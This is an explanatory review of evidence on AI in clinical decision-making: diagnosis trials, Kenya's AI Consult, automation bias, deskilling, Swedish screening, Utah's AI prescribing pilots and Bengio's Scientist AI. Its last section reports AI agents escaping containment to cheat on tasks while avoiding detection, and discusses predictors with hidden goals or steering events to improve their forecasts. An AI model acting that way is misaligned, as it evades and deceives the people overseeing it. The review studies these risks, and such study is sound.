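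The trial compared two versions of this routine. In one, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first wrote their answers using their usual sources, then pasted them into the AI with the case and revised them after reading its response.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual sources | 75% |
| Doctors with AI as a second opinion | 82% |
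| Doctors with AI as a first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (median about 90%) |

Both versions improved the doctors' scores, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The 75 per cent is the average for the second group's own first answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at each case again. The AI's own score, based on 30 responses, wasn't significantly different from the doctors' scores with its help, and there was again no sign of synergy.

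Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the collaborative design, because GPT-4 alone had scored about as well in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but their trial had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot. Their doctors also had more experience with AI than those in the earlier trial, and a member of the research team showed them how to paste in the full case. The demonstration alone might explain much of the benefit, since a model can only use the facts it receives.

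For the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient, the second opinion raised the doctor's score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

An earlier version of *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) quotes the instructions, which required the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers. The model often failed to do this independently. The researchers compared 29 cases from each group. When the model had seen a doctor's three diagnoses, its own analysis included all three in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when it hadn't seen them.

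A doctor could easily mistake this echo of her own opinion for confirmation. The pooling experiments showed that a second opinion is most useful when it's independent. Software could keep the model's opinion independent by giving it only the case at first and adding the doctor's answers in a separate step.

### How the AI explains a diagnosis

The form of the advice can also affect how doctors use it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

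| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was clearly different from zero.

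Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise when the AI is wrong. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong answers more often than those who saw the ranked list, but only about as often as those who saw just a diagnosis. The reasoning therefore doesn't seem to have made errors easier to notice than a diagnosis alone did.

The formats also changed the accuracy of the AI's advice. Across only 20 cases, step-by-step prompting gave the AI one more correct answer (5 percentage points) than the single-diagnosis format, and three more (15 points) than the first choices on the ranked lists. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for the AI's accuracy. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers considered only cases that the AI got right in every format or wrong in every format. They note that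 this comparison excludes the cases in which the advice could make the most difference.

The ranked list is a warning to designers that giving a doctor several options may not protect her judgment. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who sees five named diagnoses may take them for a complete set and stop considering others. Shi and colleagues had seen a similar problem with unranked options.

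### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training and can diagnose and prescribe independently. In early 2025 Penda gave a random half of its officers AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check the electronic record during each visit.

The tool runs in the background. When an officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, it sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice the officer may open. Red opens a warning that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can then leave her decision unchanged.

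Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI Consult tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (one fewer for every 18 visits) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (one fewer for every 14 visits).

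These are large improvements for ordinary care, but the doctors on the panel judged only written notes. If the tool led officers to write fuller notes, the care may have looked better than it was. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

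Patients' own reports did not differ significantly between the two groups. In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other. The calls reached fewer than 40 per cent of patients.

### Good advice that nobody used

Penda measured whether officers acted on the tool's advice mainly by the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. The software also ran silently for officers without access, so Penda could calculate the same share for them. At first the share was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, which suggests that seeing the warnings made little difference.

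Some of the reasons were practical. Responses were slow when many officers used the tool at once. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had already left for the pharmacy, which made it awkward to change the plan. Early versions also gave too many warnings. Penda made the software faster, asked officers to write their notes during the visit, and had respected colleagues coach them. It also showed officers how their rates of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'.

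The share of visits with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20 per cent in the AI group but stayed at about 40 per cent in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3 per cent in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7 per cent afterwards. Officers also seem to have learned from the tool, because the share of visits in which its first response was red in at least one category fell from 45 to 35 per cent. But the officers who left the most warnings unresolved did not improve.

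Unused advice is therefore partly a problem of training and scheduling, which a clinic can fix. But ranking staff by how many warnings they resolve also gives them a reason to clear warnings even when the software is wrong. An officer might reword her notes until the warning disappears, without changing the treatment.

Korom and colleagues considered two deaths potentially preventable if staff had seen and followed the software's advice. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the software repeatedly recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when warnings did not always appear, and the researchers could not establish whether the officer had seen them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died. The software had recommended a closer examination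 of the heart and lungs, but it was running in the background and did not show its advice to staff.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned officers, rather than patients, to work with or without the tool, because an officer who used it for only some patients would probably remember what she had learned from it when treating the others.

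The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed the reported events without knowing which officers had used AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0 per cent). The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one, so the unadjusted odds ratio is

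(102/4,591) ÷ (94/4,560) ≈ 1.08.

This means the odds were about 8 per cent higher with AI. But the trial's adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which corresponds to odds 23 per cent lower with AI.

The two figures probably differ mainly because the groups had different mixes of clinics. The Pipeline clinic supplied 585 patients to the group without AI and 90 to the AI group, while Zimmerman supplied 401 and 1,088. Clinics can differ in how sick their patients are, how easily patients return and how well the staff work. If the AI group draws a larger share of its patients from clinics where treatment often fails, its overall failure rate can be higher even if AI lowers the rate at every clinic.

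An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk clinic | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Higher-risk clinic | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Both together | 90 of 4,500 (2.0%) | 96 of 4,500 (2.1%) |

AI reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the combined rate is slightly higher with AI because more of the AI group's patients attended the higher-risk clinic. The trial's adjustment accounts for such differences between clinics. It also accounts for differences between officers, so a few busy officers with many failures have less influence on the result. The trial's estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which is consistent with this explanation.

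The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't show that AI Consult prevented treatment failures, because its confidence interval includes 1, the value for no effect. In absolute terms, the estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

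The tool also caused no harm that the reviewers could identify, and they attributed none of the 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths during the study to the AI. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Better notes and plans, similar outcomes

The family doctors also rated notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were about 70 per cent higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. For several reasons, this improvement might have little effect on treatment failure.

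Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients would recover whatever the officer did. The 2025 study found about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one treatment error in 50 led to a failure within two weeks, avoiding 72 errors would prevent only one or two of the roughly 20 failures that would normally occur per 1,000 patients. A trial of this size could not reliably detect that difference. The researchers estimated that detecting modest effects on rare events such as hospitalisation and death would require more than 100,000 patients.

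Notes can also improve without treatment changing. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, which may have improved the notes more than the care. Among patients with a fever, 76 per cent received antibiotics in the AI group and 79 per cent in the other. Officers with the AI were also no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. Even if they had been, most of the benefit would have come long after the trial's 14 days.

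Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of quality. In the 2025 study, 7.9 per cent of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have gone elsewhere because they expected a prescription and didn't get one. A measure that counts return visits could therefore penalise an officer for correctly withholding an antibiotic.

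The tool could still be worth using without a measurable health benefit. It cost about 4 US cents per patient, excluding building the system and training staff, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group.

AI has had clearer effects in narrower medical tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, but finding a tumour is much closer to a health benefit than improving a clinical note.

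### A review of 1,000 serious warnings

In the Kenyan trial, the panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings, the AI's most serious advice, and judged both the warnings and the officers' responses.

| Question | Findings in 1,000 warnings |
|---|---|
| Was the AI's advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely: 494; mostly: 424; neutral: 40; somewhat unsafe or inappropriate: 31; unsafe and inappropriate: 11 |
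| Did the officer follow it? | Fully: 195; partly: 573; not at all: 232 |
| Was the officer's response justified? | Yes: 284; no: 716 |

The panel considered about 92 per cent of the advice safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 19.5 per cent of it, and the panel judged only 28.4 per cent of their responses justified.

Poor advice also can't explain most of the 716 unjustified responses, because only 82 warnings fell short of "mostly" safe and appropriate. Even if officers responded badly to all 82, at least 634 unjustified responses were to good advice. Officers rejected only 232 warnings completely, so in at least 484 of the unjustified responses they had followed some or all of the advice. The usual fault was probably following part of the advice and leaving out something important.

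Officers could reject any of the software's advice, but the panel considered the advice unsafe or inappropriate in only 42 warnings. The veto could protect patients from that advice, but it also let officers leave much more good advice unused. Checking only that staff can overrule the software doesn't show a clinic whether they correct more errors than they add.

An earlier study suggests that clinicians weren't especially good at choosing which advice to reject. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from a 2024 version of the tool, which gave advice when an officer pressed a button. Officers made no changes in response to the AI in 62 per cent of records. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 records, and officers adopted at least some of it in 67 of them. They rejected it in the other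 48, so their ability to overrule the AI had some value, but they were at least as ready to act on harmful advice as on advice in general. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

A clinic could keep the veto and make it more useful by requiring a reason for overruling a red warning, asking a second clinician to look at the most dangerous cases, or regularly reviewing what happened after officers overruled the AI. These measures would take time, and Penda's experience suggests that staff would start ignoring interruptions if there were too many.

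### Why the review doesn't support removing the clinician

The trial compared officers who had AI with officers who did not, and had no group in which the AI acted alone. It therefore provides no direct evidence that patients would do better if the AI's advice took effect automatically.

The 1,000 warnings are also a selective sample. They show how good the advice was when the AI had detected a serious problem, but they exclude problems it missed. An AI acting alone would also be responsible for the visits where it missed something, and the 2025 study gives some idea of how many there might be. The doctors who rated the notes found a treatment error in 33.6 per cent of visits where the tool's last response about treatment was green. The equivalent figure for diagnosis was 20.5 per cent.

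The AI also relied on an officer to talk to the patient, examine her and record what mattered. In three of the patient safety reports from the 2025 study, the AI couldn't have helped because the history or notes were incomplete, or the patient left before the visit ended. The AI suggested corrections to a plan that a person had already made, which is easier than managing the visit from the beginning.

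The panel had to judge the officers' decisions from the records, so some may have been better than they looked. One officer complained that the software flagged injections even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others said it recommended drugs that weren't available locally. An automatic system would need some way to get this information before it wrote a prescription.

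Penda could test some of this safely by having the AI write a complete plan in the background, before the officer enters hers, and asking independent doctors to compare the two. That would show which plan the doctors preferred, but not how patients would have fared under the AI's plan.

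## Over-reliance, lost skill and autonomous AI in medicine, 2023–2026

Penda's clinical officers often left good advice unused. Clinicians also follow bad advice. This weakens the main safety argument for keeping them in charge, because a doctor who adopts the software's errors can't protect patients from them.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

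Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given faulty ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1 per cent with faulty ones.

A wrong recommendation probably lowered scores more than these averages suggest, because three of the six cases contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those three, scores on the other three would have been about 28 points lower.

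The course didn't fully protect physicians from faulty AI advice. All of them had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu made a more basic objection, that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician might just as easily repeat a wrong diagnosis from a colleague's note. If so, the trial measured the ordinary effect of bad information and is weak evidence of automation bias. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give physicians identical wrong advice, tell half of them that it came from AI and half that it came from a human expert, and compare both groups with physicians who received no advice. If people trust machines too much in particular, the physicians told that the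 advice came from AI should make more errors than those told it came from an expert.

In one experiment Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, which supports the objection. But this changes the explanation more than the practical risk. A faulty model can still mislead more people than a mistaken colleague, because it can give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it.

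Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The drop in accuracy may be smaller in real screening, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and no patient depended on the answers.

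Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI that marked suspicious areas. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but unlike the Pakistani trial, it included a comparison without AI. A veto doesn't help with such misses, because the software makes no recommendation for the reader to reject.

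### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Reliance on AI might also affect a doctor's work when the AI is switched off. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, this raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. In a second trial with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent.

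Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI routinely. Sánchez reports that in the three months before, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

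The fall in detection is consistent with deskilling, but it could have other causes. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or detection may already have been falling for an unrelated reason. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but that can only account for differences the centres recorded. The endoscopists may also have kept their skill but become less watchful because they had got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. A stronger study would randomly assign some endoscopists to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then have them all work without it.

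Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to testing whether any loss of skill lasts. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

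| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting performance. Six of the 13 endoscopists did worse than at the start, five did better and two were unchanged.

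Both studies can be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on a system that didn't help them.

However, the Norwegian trial could have missed a moderate loss of skill. The confidence interval for its experienced group includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced endoscopists also gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

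Other results are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists trained with AI later did better on their own than those trained conventionally. It included only six people, so differences in talent could explain the result. The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy comes mainly from the Polish study, which nobody seems to have replicated with the same design.

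Even if the Polish loss is real, a clinic that uses AI could still find more adenomas overall. Suppose AI raises detection by 9 percentage points when it is on, roughly the gain in the second randomised trial, and using it lowers detection by 6 points in examinations without it. The clinic will then find more adenomas if it uses AI in more than 6 ÷ (9 + 6), or 40 per cent, of examinations. These figures come from different countries, and the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from AI, so the real threshold could be much higher.

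### Letting AI decide how many people read a scan

The Swedish trial that found more breast cancers with AI, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), delegated a narrower decision to software, namely how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the country's screening programme. In the AI group, the software sent most scans to one radiologist and those it rated riskiest to two. It also highlighted suspicious areas, but a person still read every scan.

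If one radiologist had read each scan, the number of readings would have halved. The actual reduction was 44 per cent, to about 112 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, which implies that two radiologists read roughly 12 per cent of scans.

Sánchez reports the results of the trial's later analyses.

| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
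| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers appear between screenings and include cancers that the readers missed. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so for the AI group it is about 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, and AI did not reduce it.

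The interval-cancer result is especially useful because it bears on the danger in the British reading experiment. If the software rated a cancer as low-risk, only one radiologist would see the scan, and she might look less carefully because of the rating. If this had happened often, the rate of interval cancers should have risen. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the other group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This showed that AI was not appreciably worse by the trial's standard, but not that it was better.

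The trial tested one AI system in one national programme. It did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have made the woman ill. It also combined sorting with highlighting, so it can't show which of the two led to the extra detections.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

AI can also screen patients without a clinician checking each result. Sánchez cites a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which software looked for diabetic eye disease, with no specialist reviewing its readings at the time. The software detected 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of people without the disease. A false alarm in this screening mostly leads to an unnecessary eye appointment, whereas a wrong prescription can do more harm because the patient takes the drug.

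In October 2025, Utah agreed to let Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, use AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The state would not enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months if the company followed an agreed procedure. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

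A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or prescription label. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent version. It then asks her whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests she needed. If everything falls within its guidelines, it approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

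The AI may not start a drug or change a dose, and the original list of 192 drugs contained no controlled substances. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. Physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent each month.

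Even a perfect record in 250 cases would be weak evidence of safety. If the AI made a serious error in 1.2 per cent of cases, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of making none in 250, because 0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. Across 192 drugs, 250 patients also averages barely more than one patient per drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a later change that partly fixes this. Each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must approve each advance. The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

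The office presents the physician's name on every renewal as a source of accountability. But under the 2025 agreement, the state won't enforce various conduct rules against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and relies on the AI. Patients can still sue, and the name gives them someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't mean that anyone considered their case.

### What the first results measured

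The published results cover the phase when physicians still approved every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. For the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a physician, and physicians thought 31 per cent of those referrals were overcautious.

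A second physician reviewed each renewal that the first didn't approve. In 97 per cent of all cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. This figure is biased in the system's favour, because the second review could only turn a disagreement with the system into an agreement. To estimate the error rate fairly, a second physician would also have to review the renewals that the first approved, and would probably reject some.

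The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, the record would look reassuring to everyone who read it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, but they would also agree when they all made the same error. It would be a better test to have a physician independently interview some of the patients. The state has started an outside evaluation.

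The office's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents in about the first three months. It also acknowledged that there was not yet robust evidence of benefit and that outside testers had found weaknesses a hostile user might exploit.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that 11 members asked the state to halt it. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision that requires someone to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. This was a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to later phases. The two sides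 have since formed a working group.

Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, warned in the same article about "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system without facing as much scrutiny as it did originally. Utah has already authorised a broader kind of prescribing. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a programme launched in September 2026 in which Nolla Health's AI assesses adults with acne and issues their first prescription.

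| Human review | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla Health's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription is sent | First 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, for every prescription | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| Afterwards, for a sample | 5–10% each month | Weekly |

Nolla's AI has more authority than Doctronic's because it diagnoses the patient, but its wrong choices can do less damage. It can select only approved creams and similar treatments from fixed pathways, and it must turn away patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in earlier use. There are no published results yet from patients who received a prescription without prior approval.

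Federal law could still stop both programmes. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic programme.

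### Practice for the person who catches errors

The irony Bainbridge described in 1983 applies to a physician who reviews AI prescriptions. She learned to recognise bad prescriptions partly by writing her own, and the AI now writes them. A better AI also gives her fewer errors to notice. If she reviews 50 renewals a day and the AI makes a serious error in one of every 100, she sees one every two working days on average. If the rate is one in 10,000, she sees one every 200 working days, and must notice it after approving thousands of harmless renewals.

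A hospital could keep its doctors in practice by having them do some work without AI. If the AI helps, the patients treated without it would get worse care so that other patients had a safer doctor, and the hospital should probably ask for their consent. For example, if AI adds 9 percentage points to adenoma detection in a clinic and doctors do one examination in ten without it, about 9 in every 1,000 patients would leave with an adenoma that the doctor would have found with AI.

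Testing doctors on old cases with known answers avoids this problem, whether they work unaided or with AI advice, some of it wrong. But doctors know when they are being tested, so a good score wouldn't prove that they are equally alert in routine work.

AI doesn't always reduce useful practice. The inexperienced Norwegians may have learned something from the marks on their screens, although the trial couldn't confirm it. AI sorting can also give people a higher proportion of the cases that matter. In MASAI, radiologists saw about 5 detected cancers per 1,000 readings under standard double reading and between 6 and 11 with AI, depending on how many of those cancers were in scans that two radiologists read. However, they had the AI's highlighting, so this wasn't the same as practice at finding cancer alone.

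A hospital could instead stop expecting a person to catch individual errors and rely on audits of many cases, but it would still need people who could take over when an audit found a serious problem. In Utah, a programme like Nolla's must stop autonomous prescribing after a severe adverse event and return every case to physician review. That is easy to arrange for a few hundred acne patients, but if AI had been handling most of the state's renewals for several years, Utah would need enough physicians with the time and recent experience to take them all back at once.

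## AI designed to predict and not to act, 2025–2026

A physician who reviews thousands of harmless prescriptions to find one bad one would do better if software picked out the few that need her attention. But she would have to trust that software, and in 2026 people had several reasons to distrust AI agents. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection.

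*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed an alternative called *Scientist AI*, a general system that would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. The proposal revives Karnofsky's tool AI, but it would also change how developers train the part that predicts.

Yoshua Bengio and his coauthors think an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning ways to affect the world. Their proposed Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence, no goals, and no affordances beyond its answers.

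### Many explanations, each with a probability

The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories about what causes what, and gives each theory a probability based on how well it explains the data. An *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer, and uses these theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true.

A theory's probability depends on its simplicity and its fit with the data. Each extra bit needed to write the theory down halves its starting weight, so

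probability of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

Suppose a hospital's records show that patients do well on a new painkiller. The drug may be safe for everyone, or it may harm people with weak kidneys, few of whom have taken it. Both theories fit the records equally well, but the kidney theory takes three more bits to write down, so it gets an eighth of the other theory's weight. If these are the only theories, the probability is 8/9 that the drug is safe for everyone and 1/9 that it harms people with weak kidneys.

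A patient with weak kidneys now needs a painkiller. Her chance of harm is 1 per cent if the drug is safe for everyone and 90 per cent if the kidney theory is right. The inference machine averages the two:

(8/9 × 0.01) + (1/9 × 0.90) ≈ 0.11.

A system that relied only on the simpler theory would have answered 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training often produces this kind of overconfidence, because a network can score just as well by using one good explanation as by using several. Real questions involve too many theories to list, so the inference machine would be a neural network that learns to approximate the average across them.

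Scientist AI would also distinguish what people write from what is true. If a nurse's note reads "patient comfortable", the system would record as fact only that the nurse wrote it. It would estimate whether the patient was comfortable, or whether the nurse was in a hurry. A base model, by contrast, learns to predict what a nurse would write, including mistakes.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

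Both parts learn from a fixed set of data. Training compares the system's probabilities with those the data support and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Nothing that happens after someone reads an answer affects the training score. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this property *consequence invariance* in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* and base a formal safety case on it.

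Under the rule, if two released versions of a forecaster did equally well on old data, developers may not choose between them by how well they forecast new events, as most developers otherwise would. A forecaster can improve its record by making the world more predictable as well as by forecasting better. For example, it might predict full wards so confidently that managers stop trying to empty them. Developers may add the new events to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

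A company would find this rule hard to follow because the rule would also prevent it from choosing between versions based on how users responded. That could become a problem for LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero as having blue-chip backers and wanting to grow quickly.

Training could still accidentally produce a network with a hidden goal. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that a theory containing a hidden agenda takes extra bits to describe, and that even ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable. They acknowledged that this threat needed more research.

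The 2026 safety case uses a theorem to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It groups all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share, the chance is at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

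The proof is short, but showing that R and C are small is hard, and Bengio and colleagues write that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect R to be small mainly because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. For example, for a chatbot to gradually damage the mental health of 100 users, over 100 critical messages each, a predictor would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 messages. If 1 per cent of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

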